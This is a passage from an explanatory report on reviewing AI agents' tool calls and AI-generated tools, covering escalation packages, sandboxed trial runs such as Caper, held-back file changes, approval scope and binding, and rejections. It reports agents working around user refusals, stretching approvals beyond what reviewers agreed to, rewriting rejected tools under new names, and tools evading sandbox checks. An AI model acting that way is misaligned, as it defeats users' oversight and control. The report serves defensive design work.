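People using the ledger took about twice as long as people using the conventional prompt, but 17 extra seconds is a short delay for a decision about a tool that will run every night. They also refused more harmless requests, 14.2% compared with 8.3%, which can matter more than the delay. In the earlier example of a tool with a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, replacing the conventional prompt with the ledger would prevent another $308 of expected loss per tool at the rates in this study. If a harmless tool is worth more than about $5,300, the additional false rejections would cost more than the ledger saves.

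#### The four design principles

The ledger begins with the user's restriction, exactly as the user wrote it, so that the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory. It then shows the exact action, with the tool, file and recipient taken from the system's records, not from the agent's description. If any of these changes after the review, the system has to check again.

The third principle is to describe the action's consequence in one statement that combines the action with the relevant history. In the invoice example, the reviewer reads that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The statement does not include a judgment about whether this is a violation. The reviewer compares it with the restriction at the top of the screen and decides. The reviewer can also check every claim by opening the recorded events behind it, and the ledger marks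 any missing evidence.

One statement was not always enough. Some requests were unsafe because of a dependency across several steps, and participants approved 7 of 30 of these with the ledger and the same number with the log. If `archive_old_orders` called a second tool that called a third, its package would probably need to describe each step in the chain.

The experiment also assumed that the consequence statements were correct. In practice a monitor has to produce them, and Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested theirs separately on 120 unsafe actions. It flagged 107, missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six because it lacked evidence. When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's instructions, the monitor caught 37.5% of violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86.2%, and false alarms on 120 harmless actions rose from five to 15. This is a good reason to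 keep the original request in the package, since the monitor did much worse with only a general idea of what is dangerous.

The separate "unknown" result is also useful for new tools, because a trial run with no recorded deletions is reassuring only if the system could observe the database.

It is unclear how well these detection rates would carry over to AI-generated tools. Participants judged single actions, not code, and half of the requests were unsafe. A reviewer who rarely sees a harmful tool may be less alert. The consequences of a tool that runs every night are also harder to state than those of a single email.

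### Do explanations make reviewers too trusting?

A clear summary may persuade a reviewer who would have been more careful without it. Several experiments have found this effect with explanations written by AI models.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI model. When the model's answer was wrong, participants' answers agreed with it 78.2% of the time if it came alone, 82.8% if it came with an explanation, and 68.2% if it came with links to sources but no explanation. Explanations also increased agreement with correct answers, so they made people more trusting in general without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

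The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none, although more careful people may also be more likely to click. An escalation package should therefore show its most important evidence on the page and link to the rest.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of an AI model's output cause the problem. They asked people to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate, and showed different groups different parts of a fact-checking model's work. The analysis covered 280 sentences on which the model had low confidence. People who saw only the model's search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the model was right, compared with 71.3% without help, and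 did no worse than people without help when it was wrong. People who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict did even better when the model was right, but significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the quoted evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores reduced it. A package that helps new reviewers may be less useful to experienced ones.

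*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to agent oversight. The researchers first tried three ways of summarising what a web-browsing agent had done. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the designs. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable.

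The researchers then built the list into a full interface and linked each requirement to the relevant part of the agent's record. Twelve people used both this interface and the ordinary display. They took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% compared with 72.9%, which is too small a difference to mean much with twelve people. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface, compared with 3.64 with the old one.

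The interface put a green tick beside each completed requirement, which probably contributed to the false confidence. The researchers had filled in these ticks from the agent's own record, so participants saw a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. An escalation package could cause the same problem with ticks beside "backed up", "tested" and "reversible", unless the system has verified each one.

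Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations need not have this effect. They think people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation should help when it makes checking much easier.

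In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people followed wrong advice. On harder mazes, people who saw explanations followed wrong advice less often than people who saw only the answer. They followed it even less often when the explanations took less effort to check, or when correct answers paid more.

A maze is much easier to check than a program, so the size of these effects may not carry over. The principle still helps separate good explanations of a tool from bad ones. "This tool follows standard practice for database maintenance" is almost impossible to check without reading all the code. "The tool uploads the orders in lines 70 to 95 and deletes them in lines 96 to 104, with no comparison in between" takes a programmer a minute or two to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly recommends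 counting an explanation as evidence only if it makes a necessary check possible.

Together, the experiments support packages that give the evidence and the consequence but leave out the verdict. The ledger did this, and its users' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than log users' confidence did. However, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues never showed participants a false consequence statement. They recommend testing deliberately wrong summaries next. Until someone does, it is unclear how often reviewers would notice an error in the package itself.

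### A package for `archive_old_orders`

The package below is for the hypothetical web shop. The owner reviews the tool, and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | May version 1 of `archive_old_orders` run every night at 02:00? | System |
| Your request | "The order page is slow. Please fix it, but keep our refund history." | Your words |
| Consequence | In a trial run on a copy of the shop's database, the tool copied 48,210 orders to cloud storage and then deleted them. The database also deleted 3,106 refund records linked to those orders. The tool had not copied these. (Open the list of deleted records.) | System |
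| Can it be undone? | Someone could restore the orders by hand from the cloud copy. After the first run, the refund records would exist only in the shop's backups, which expire after 14 days. | System |
| Permissions requested | Sending files to the cloud storage service. Use of the database administrator's account, which can change every table. | System |
| Why the system stopped it | It deletes live data and contacts a server outside the approved list. The agent has permission for neither. | System |
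| Code | 150 lines of Python. Upload in lines 70–95, deletion in lines 96–104. (Open the code.) | System |
| Why a new tool | "Old orders slow down the page, and no existing tool can move them." | Agent |
| | The agent's search of the library found four tools that read orders and none that moves them. | System |
| Tests | Six passed. All of them used made-up orders without refunds. | System |
| Unknown | Whether the tool deletes orders after an incomplete upload: the code for a failed upload never ran. Whether removing old orders makes the page faster: nobody measured it. | System |
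| Safer alternatives | Add a database index, which speeds up searches and deletes nothing. Copy the old orders but leave them in the shop. The agent has tried neither. | Automated reviewer |

The owner can compare the second and third rows in a few seconds and see that the tool would remove most of what the requester asked to keep. The owner can find this problem without reading Python, even though the package doesn't label the tool unsafe.

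A programmer who read all 150 lines might not notice that running the tool also deletes refund records, because the code deletes only orders and the database is set up to delete each order's refund records with it. The trial run exposed this because it recorded what happened to the data. The package also has a row showing that the tool's account can change every table. That should prompt a question even if the refund records were safe, because a tool that deletes old orders doesn't need that much access.

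A poor package for the same tool might look like this:

> **The agent wants to run `archive_old_orders`.**
> This tool archives old orders to the cloud so that the order page loads faster. It follows standard practice for database maintenance. All six tests passed. Risk: medium.
> Allow / Always allow / Deny

Little of this is plainly false, since the tool does archive old orders and the tests did pass. But the text comes from the agent, isn't labeled as such, and leaves out the owner's instruction to keep the refund history. Neither the text nor the tool's name, which the agent chose, mentions a deletion. The name matters because 25.2% of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they focus on the command or title of a request.

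The owner also can't tell that the tool would run every night with an administrator's access, or that nobody has measured whether it makes the page faster. "Risk: medium" comes with no reason the owner could check, and with no alternatives listed, "Deny" seems to mean keeping a slow page. Someone who clicks "Allow" would probably learn about the refund records when a customer disputes an old refund. If that happens more than two weeks after the first run, the last backup that contained them will have expired.

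## Running the tool before anyone approves it

The trial run of `archive_old_orders` revealed a deletion that was not visible in the tool's code. A reviewer who reads only the code can miss such effects because what a program does also depends on the other programs it calls and the data it finds.

In an example from *Shall We Approve?*, a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The Makefile, a file in the project, determines what `make clean` does. In one project, the command deletes only the build folder, which the next build recreates, but in another it deletes the source code and version history. A permission prompt would show the same text in both cases.

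Real users run into this problem too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files that users and security researchers posted between February 2024 and March 2026. In 207 of them, the agent did real harm or someone demonstrated an attack. Among the cases where the reports made clear whether the user could recover the data, 40% ended in permanent loss of some or all of it.

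Problems with user approval contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt did not show what a command such as `python3 setup.py` would do. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts lead users to allow everything. The counts are consistent with this explanation but cannot prove it, because people mostly post when something has gone wrong and the study has no comparison group with better prompts.

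### How Caper tries out a command

An effects report is a short record of what a tool did to files, data and networks in a trial run. Caper, which researchers at Singapore Management University published in October 2026, produces one for every shell command an agent proposes. Caper works in five steps.

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the sandbox, a container that holds the project and has no network connection.
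2. It runs the command in the sandbox and records the system calls, which show the files the command reads or changes, the programs it starts and the connections it attempts. The agent does not see the output yet.
3. It compares the project before and after the run and condenses the recording into an effects report.
4. An automated reviewer reads the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and the effects report, and then allows or blocks the command.
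5. If the reviewer allows it, the sandbox keeps the changes and the agent receives the output, so the command never has to run twice. If the reviewer blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The third step matters because a raw recording is too long to read. On one benchmark, the median recording was 62.5 KB and the median effects report was 0.9 KB, roughly 150 words. The report keeps lasting changes to files, attempted connections, visible output and any reading of passwords or keys. For small text files, it includes a content diff showing the text the command added and removed. It also gives the number of events left out, so the reviewer can tell whether the report is complete.

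In one test, an agent ran `check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project and was supposed to check its dependencies. The effects report showed that the script had read a file of passwords and then tried to connect to outside addresses. The sandbox had stopped the connections, and the reviewer blocked the command.

In another test, similar to the web shop one, a user asked for a database migration, and the project's migration command also deleted three tables. The effects report showed only that the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The reviewer blocked the command because the smaller file suggested data loss and there was no backup. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

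The sandbox adds about 0.5 seconds to commands that the reviewer allows and 1.5 seconds to commands that it blocks. The reviewer takes about 3 seconds, with or without the effects report.

### Results against six other systems

A checker can score well on safety by stopping the agent from doing much. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that predicts each action's consequences and blocks actions that look dangerous. When they reversed its predictions, the agent's safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1 out of 100, but its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7.

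Caper's evaluation guards against this by pairing dangerous tasks with harmless ones. In each of the 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user never mentioned. The matching harmless task has the same request and command, but its tool does only its job. The researchers also used SABER, a benchmark of 682 tasks in which an ordinary development request can lead to harm such as a leaked password.

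| System | Harm on SABER | Harm when hidden in the tool | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE (fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
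| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

CARE, the three guardrail models and Claude Code's auto mode check the text of the request, the command or the conversation. They did little against harm hidden in a tool because that text was the same in the harmful and harmless twins. Qwen3Guard, for example, blocked nothing in these tasks, so it had no false alarms.

The researchers corrected SABER's scoring, which had counted some harmless commands as harmful. Caper also had the lowest rate under the original scoring, at 9.0% compared with 16.0% for the next lowest, so the correction does not explain its lead.

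Some of the rival systems also use smaller models than Caper, which makes the comparison less fair. A better test keeps Caper's reviewer and changes only the evidence it gets. This test gave the following results on the 102 dangerous tasks and their twins.

| Evidence, in addition to the conversation | Harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Effects predicted by a model that read the code | 3.9% | 61.8% |
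| Effects report without the content diff | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Full effects report | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The trial run mainly helped the reviewer recognise harmless tools. When the reviewer was given predictions instead, it prevented at least as much harm but still blocked most of the harmless twins. These included every twin whose tool was a compiled program, because the predicting model could not read compiled programs.

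Removing the content diff raised the share of tasks with harm from 7.8% (8 tasks) to 13.7% (14 tasks). All of the increase came from tools that overwrite a file, where harm rose from 3 tasks to 10. A deletion is obvious from a list of changed files, but an overwritten file may look like an ordinary edit unless the reviewer sees its contents.

### Would a human reviewer benefit?

Caper's reviewer was an AI model, so we can only infer that effects reports would help people. In the ledger experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw the consequences, which supports this inference. But those consequences came from a log of past actions rather than a trial run.

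*ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) is the closest study with human participants. Its tool runs a shell script in a simulated copy of the user's files and shows what each line changes. Seven programmers tried it, and all gave the sandboxing the top rating for helpfulness. One said he could now "very confidently run the entire script". The study did not measure whether the tool helped them notice more of a script's harmful effects. The prototype's sandbox was also incomplete. A script that used a full file path could still change the real files, so users could trust a trial run more than its protection justified.

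When Caper's researchers replaced its reviewer with a weaker model, the effects report cut the share of harmless twins the model blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The weaker model may have become less suspicious of all tools. A hurried person could react the same way to a tidy report, so researchers should test effects reports on people, with both harmful and harmless tools, before anyone relies on them.

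### An effects report for `archive_old_orders`

Caper's sandbox would not be enough to test the shop's tool, because the tool needs a database and a cloud storage service. The sandbox would also need a copy of the database and a stand-in for the storage service that accepts uploads but sends nothing outside the sandbox. The effects report could then look like the one below. Its figures are invented to match the package in the previous section.

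| Effect | Observed in the trial run |
|---|---|
| Run | Version 1, with a cutoff of two years. Finished without an error. |
| Orders | 61,870 before, 13,660 after. The tool deleted 48,210. |
| Refund records | 3,940 before, 834 after. The database deleted 3,106 when the tool deleted the orders they belonged to. |
| Example of a deleted refund | Order 10482, €35.00, "arrived damaged" |
| Network | The tool sent 48,210 orders to the stand-in for cloud storage. It sent no refund records and contacted no other address. |
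| Passwords used | Database administrator |
| Files | No changes outside the workspace |
| Not observed | The real storage service, a failed upload, any other cutoff |

The row with one deleted refund shows the owner what kind of data the tool deletes, as a content diff would. "3,106 records" could be temporary data that nobody needs, but the owner will recognise a refund to a customer.

The report gives counts for each table because the size of the database alone would reveal too little. In Caper's migration test, the smaller file was suspicious because a migration should not remove much data. But `archive_old_orders` is supposed to shrink the database, so a reviewer who saw only the size would probably think the tool had worked.

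### Holding changes back for review

Caper asks for a decision after each trial run. YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built after studying the 290 reports, lets the agent keep working and holds all its file changes until the user has reviewed them. The agent sees its changes as if they had been applied, but the original files stay the same. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed, and the agent can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. At the end, the user sees the combined changes and accepts or discards them, and the agent cannot accept them itself.

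A file system can undo a deletion, but it can't undo a program reading a password. YoloFS therefore asks the user before a program opens a sensitive file. The prompt names the file, for example a private key, so the user doesn't have to guess which files a command will access.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it saw the changes but thought they belonged to the task. For example, one script copied a program to a test folder and then deleted the source code, and the agent took this for a normal part of deployment. The user could still have rejected the changes, but the researchers did not test whether real users would.

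This also affects the comparison with Caper. The 35.3% for YoloFS counts harmful changes that the agent left for the user to review, not changes that a user had accepted. The comparison also used a rebuilt version of only the part of YoloFS that the agent sees, without the questions about sensitive files. The agent undid nothing in 36 of the 102 tasks, and 33 of those ended in harm, which shows that an agent is an unreliable reviewer of its own commands. The comparison did not measure how well YoloFS works with a careful user.

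Holding changes back can also reduce interruptions. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code asked the user 0.4 questions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed almost all the tasks either way. The owner of a new tool could inspect the results of its first real run before they become permanent. But YoloFS covers only files on the user's computer, so it would not hold back changes that `archive_old_orders` makes to a database on another server.

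### Finding everything the code could do

A trial run shows what a tool did once. Static analysis examines the tool's code, without running it, to find out what the tool could do on any run. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, describes the aim as finding the largest set of effects a script could have and checking that set against the permissions the script's author declared. A sound analysis never misses a possible effect, but it may flag effects that would never occur.

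*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University, 2026) describes a prototype that turns such an analysis into a short summary of a tool's effects. In one example, a tool that is supposed to write text to a file also sends usage statistics over the network, which its description doesn't mention. The analysis finds both effects. A trial run would too, but it could miss the network traffic if the tool sent statistics only once a week.

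However, the analysis cannot determine which file the tool will write to, because the agent chooses the file each time it uses the tool. Under a rule such as "write only in the workspace", the analysis would therefore reject the tool even if the agent always chose a permitted file. Adam and colleagues solve this by wrapping each risky operation in its own small sandbox, which checks the actual file name just before writing. The analysis then only has to confirm that the code uses these sandboxes for every risky operation and does not tamper with their settings. This could suit AI-generated tools, because it does not require trusting whoever wrote the code.

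They compared four set-ups in three scenarios, each with a legitimate and a harmful version.

| Set-up | Legitimate versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Static analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The researchers designed all six test cases themselves, so the results show that the combination can work but not how often it would. They also supplied the correct policy for each case, which is often the difficult part in practice. The prototype analyses tools written in Rust, where a program's effects are relatively easy to trace. Tracing them is harder in Python and JavaScript, and the analysis does not extend into shell commands, databases or web services. For `archive_old_orders`, a version of the analysis for Python could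 report that the tool deletes orders, but it would miss the deletion of the refund records.

Simpler code scanners have larger gaps. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested nine deliberately vulnerable programs that offer tools to agents. Their scanner, which searches code for risky patterns, flagged both Python programs but none of the seven in JavaScript, a language it did not support. A sandbox test, which ran the programs with hostile inputs, flagged all nine. But the study included no safe programs, and five of the JavaScript programs got identical risk scores despite having different flaws. The sandbox test may have reacted to something they had in common, such as how they start up.

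### What a trial run cannot show

#### Behaviour on other inputs

One of the scripts in the ShellVis study deletes the folders listed in a text file, and it can go wrong if the file contains a blank line. A trial run on a file without a blank line would not reveal this problem. Similarly, a trial of `archive_old_orders` tests it only on the orders in the shop on the day of the trial.

More trial runs can help if someone chooses inputs that are likely to expose problems. For instance, making the stand-in for cloud storage fail halfway through the upload would show whether the tool still deletes the orders. Static analysis can find the types of effect the tool could have on any input, including a deletion that never happened in the trial, but it cannot determine whether a particular order should be deleted.

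Narrower permissions can close much of this gap. The shop could take away the tool's right to delete orders directly and let it call a small database procedure that deletes only orders that are at least a year old and have no refund. That limit holds on every input, including those nobody thought of. Restricting the account to the orders table would not protect the refund records, because common databases delete linked records without checking whether the account may delete them.

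#### Behaviour at a later date

Caper notes that a tool's behavior may depend on the time, on chance or on its surroundings. A malicious tool could also detect the sandbox and behave well while inside it, and neither of Caper's benchmarks included such a tool. Static analysis could find a harmful instruction set to run on a certain date, as long as the instruction is already in the code. If the tool downloads the instruction later, the analysis could only show that the tool downloads something. Running the tool under an account with no access to customer data would protect that data whenever the instruction ran.

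A harmless tool can also become dangerous when its surroundings change. Suppose the shop adds a table of warranties next year and links it to the orders in the same way as the refunds. `archive_old_orders` would then delete warranties, even though its code had not changed and the original trial run was accurate. Analysing the code again would not reveal this, so the system would have to repeat the trial run whenever the structure of the database changes.

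#### Effects on outside systems

Caper disconnects the network during the trial because restoring a snapshot cannot undo a sent email or a payment. The trial therefore shows only what the tool tried to send, not how real services would respond. For example, a stand-in for cloud storage may accept every request, while the real service rejects large files or deletes them after 30 days.

Static analysis does not help much here because it cannot examine the other company's software. Permissions can limit the damage. For example, a key could let the tool add files to one storage folder but not read or delete anything. But someone has to test the real service to find out whether the uploads work. The owner could let the tool upload ten orders without deleting them, then check that all ten are there and still readable.

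#### Several actions together

Zhao and colleagues also tested each agent action in a sandbox before allowing it. With one model, this raised the safety score from 76.8 to 84.7, but violations still occurred later in the tasks. Static analysis of one tool has the same weakness. Permissions that take the agent's earlier actions into account can help. In one of the Brown scenarios, an agent copied a secret key into a project before publishing the project, and the system prevented the leak by hiding the file containing the key from the publishing command.

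## What approving, modifying and rejecting each do

After a trial run and a look at the escalation package, the reviewer has to give a decision that a program can enforce, so each possible decision needs a definition that states what happens next. Without one, approving `archive_old_orders` could mean that the agent may run it tonight, or that every agent in the organization may run it for years. Rejecting it could end the matter, or could lead the agent to write a second tool that deletes the same orders.

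| Decision | What the system should do next |
|---|---|
| Approve | Run or store this exact version, within a stated scope, until a stated date |
| Modify | Hold the tool, apply the change, and check the result before anything runs |
| Reject | Block the tool, give the agent the reason, and block other routes to the same effect |

Most current interfaces do less than this, since they handle single calls and not stored tools.

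### Approval needs a scope, an end and a name

An approval can cover one run, one task or the tool library. Approval for one run lets the tool execute once on particular inputs. Approval for a task lets it run as often as the agent needs until the task is over. Approval for the library lets the agent keep the tool for later tasks and lets other agents that share the library use it.

Products commonly offer the two shorter scopes. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users of Codex, its coding agent, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. OpenAI's kit for building agents offers a similar choice. Its JavaScript guide, *Human-in-the-loop*, describes an "always approve" setting that covers the same tool for the rest of the run. In the Python guide of the same name, an ordinary approval covers only a single call, which has its own identifier.

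An expiry date limits how much risk one decision can cover. At the nightly risk assumed earlier for `archive_old_orders`, a 30-night approval carries a 0.3% chance of destroying orders, compared with 3.6% for a year. The approval should also end early if the code, its permissions or the database structure changes, because the trial run is then no longer evidence of what the tool would do.

The record has to include who approved the tool. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from a web publishing system, describes a fault that let a destructive tool call run with no record of who had approved it. When the software failed to save the approval, it only logged a warning and continued. The new design stops the run instead. Amazon Web Services' *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends logging the reviewer's identity, reasons and time of decision. The system can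 also use the reviewer's name to determine whom to ask when the approval expires.

### How one approval becomes a standing permission

Claude Code users can write an allow-rule, which lets matching shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one. Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for whole programming languages, such as one that matches every command starting with `python`. Anthropic considers these essentially equivalent to allowing any shell command. If these percentages all describe the same users, almost everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

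A rule like this also covers tools that the agent has yet to write. Suppose that in March the shop's owner allowed all Python commands to avoid repeatedly approving a harmless test. In June the agent writes `archive_old_orders` and runs it with Python. The March rule already covers the command, so the owner gets no prompt to approve or reject it. A sandbox or a restricted database account could still stop the tool.

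Many users have gone further than writing rules. Anthropic also found that 62% had turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Anthropic had a reason to present these figures, because it was using them to support a switch from human to automated review. But *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`. Neither finding measures how often the rules led to harm.

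The practitioner study by Salerno and colleagues, published in October 2026, gives reasons not to treat repeated approval as a preference and offer the user a permanent rule. The researchers conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines. Of the 107 survey participants who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time and 20.6% approved by default. One interviewee stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, and another often approved in a rush to deliver something. In the same survey, 22.4% refused blanket permissions and wanted the agent to ask every time.

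Automated reviewers can also misread earlier approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* examines dangerous actions that the company's automated reviewer let through. In most cases, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, a similar action had been approved earlier, but the company notes that "one approval isn't a pattern". Putting the scope of an approval in writing leaves less room for such guesses.

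Both companies have tried to limit broad rules. Claude Code's auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, and restores it when the user leaves that mode. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users to allow precise commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, rather than everything that starts with `python`.

A standing permission can also have limits. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built an approval system in which the reviewer can allow similar calls in future. Each input must keep its approved value unless the permission explicitly lets it vary within a limit. For instance, the system can let a payment amount vary up to a maximum, but never the recipient, account, file path or web address. The permission covers one tool in one session and has a maximum number of uses and an expiry date.

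Even limited standing permissions amplify the effect of how carefully the reviewer checked the original request. In simulations, Kodathala and colleagues measured how often an agent could stretch an approval beyond what the reviewer had agreed to. When the reviewer read requests but sometimes missed a detail, offering standing permissions reduced the agent's success rate from 20% to zero. When the reviewer approved 30% of requests without reading them, offering standing permissions raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because each careless approval also covered later uses. The researchers chose the reviewers' error rates, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

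### Approving exact code and exact effects

The action that runs can differ from the one the reviewer saw, so an approval has to identify exactly what it permits. Kodathala and colleagues call this effect binding. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent could not produce the approval itself and the approval is tied to the exact action that runs. Similarly, under European rules for online payments, the code a customer enters is valid only for one amount and one payee.

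Their system, ASU, binds an approval in five steps.

1. A gateway on a separate machine, which the agent cannot control, turns the requested call into a standard description with the tool, its inputs and everyone who would receive something.
2. The gateway computes a digest of the description, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes.
3. It shows the reviewer a card made from that description. The agent's own explanation appears in a separate box with a label saying it may be false.
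4. If the reviewer agrees, their phone signs the fingerprint.
5. The gateway runs the description it has stored, once, before the approval expires. If the agent sends different inputs in the meantime, nothing runs.

In scripted tests, four kinds of misuse that begin after approval succeeded every time when the approval named only the session or run, but never against ASU. This result is expected from ASU's design. A formal proof confirms the binding and single use of approvals under stated assumptions, such as that the page on the phone shows the right card.

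Existing software is much less strict. The researchers audited ten agent runtimes, the programs that run an agent and its tools, and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three held the agent to the approved call, one did so partly, and four allowed the call to change after approval. The researchers judged that none of the ten runtimes produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft for an internet standard, proposes a format for such a record, in which a person signs one exact action.

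The card also improved decisions, at least when AI models made them. Fifteen models reviewed the same requests. They refused 30% of the harmful ones when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. They also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, and none when they saw only the description. Placeholder text in the test messages caused most of those refusals of harmless requests, and the rate would have been 2% without the refusals it caused. No people took part, so it is unclear how much a card like this would help a human reviewer.

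The fingerprint of an AI-generated tool needs to cover more than that of a single call, because the agent could rewrite all 150 lines of code without changing the name `archive_old_orders` or the two-year cutoff. It should include the tool's code, package dependencies, permissions, schedule and input limits.

The same code can run on different data later, so the approval should also include limits, based on the effects report, that the system can check during each run. In the trial, 13,660 orders from the past two years remained in the shop, about 19 per day. Once the backlog is gone, the tool should delete roughly that many each night. If it tries to delete more than 100 orders, or even one refund record, the database can cancel the whole deletion.

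### Modifying the code, the inputs or the permissions

A reviewer who mostly likes a tool can change what it does, what it works on or what it can access. These changes need different amounts of checking.

Changing the code creates a new tool. The earlier tests, trial run and risk score apply only to the old code, and a small edit can make things worse. Suppose the shop's owner wants to protect refunded orders and adds a line to skip them, but only in the part of the code that uploads orders. The new version still deletes those orders, but no longer copies them first. Even though the owner may feel sure of a line they wrote, the system should give the edited tool a new version number and repeat every check. Repairs by AI models need the same treatment, since some of the guardrail tools that Yang and colleagues studied still had flaws after repair.

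The owner could change the tool's inputs without changing its code, for example by raising the cutoff from two years to three or having the tool process ten orders as a test. The system should then repeat the trial run with the new inputs, because the old one covered only a two-year cutoff. Raising the cutoff would not fix the problem with refunds, because the tool would still delete some refund records, though fewer.

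Narrowing the permissions is often the safest change because the reviewer doesn't have to understand or rewrite the code. If the owner removes the tool's permission to delete anything, it cannot delete refund records on any input. At worst, it stops with an error. Practitioners seem comfortable with this kind of limit. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds of access, and 56.1% wanted finer control over what agents can do or reach.

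A tool can behave badly when it loses only some of its permissions. If the owner removes the right to upload orders but leaves the right to delete them, `archive_old_orders` might fail to copy the orders and delete them anyway. The reviewer should remove the most damaging permission first, and the system should run the trial again with the remaining permissions.

The agent also has to learn about the change, or it will continue as if its original request had gone through. *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the widely used agent-building kit LangChain, describes a note informing the model that a person has replaced its call. The guide also advises reviewers to keep edits small, because a large change may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach, run the tool several times or do something unexpected.

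### Rejecting a tool without inviting a workaround

Agents try to finish their tasks, so after a refusal they look for another way, which is often what the user wants. When the automated reviewer in Codex refuses an action, the agent gets the reason. Trębacz and colleagues found that in OpenAI's internal use, the agent then finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. In their illustrative example of 720 reviewed actions, the reviewer refused seven. Four of these refusals led to a safer alternative and three to a question to the user.

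After a rejection, an agent sometimes tries another approach that leads to the same harm. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. After a while, the agent stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner felt it had worked around the refusals and couldn't tell whether the new approach respected them.

The researchers conclude that people need a way to say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. "Don't read my password file" leaves the agent free to get the password elsewhere, while "Don't do anything that requires my password" rules that out. For an AI-generated tool, refusing the whole approach is usually right, because the agent can quickly rewrite a rejected deletion tool under a new name.

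OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that, after a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround or indirect means. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative; otherwise it must stop and ask. Claude Code similarly tells its agent to find a safer path and not work around the block. A model following these instructions may misjudge what counts as the same outcome, so the shop's owner can enforce a refusal more reliably by withholding the right to delete orders.

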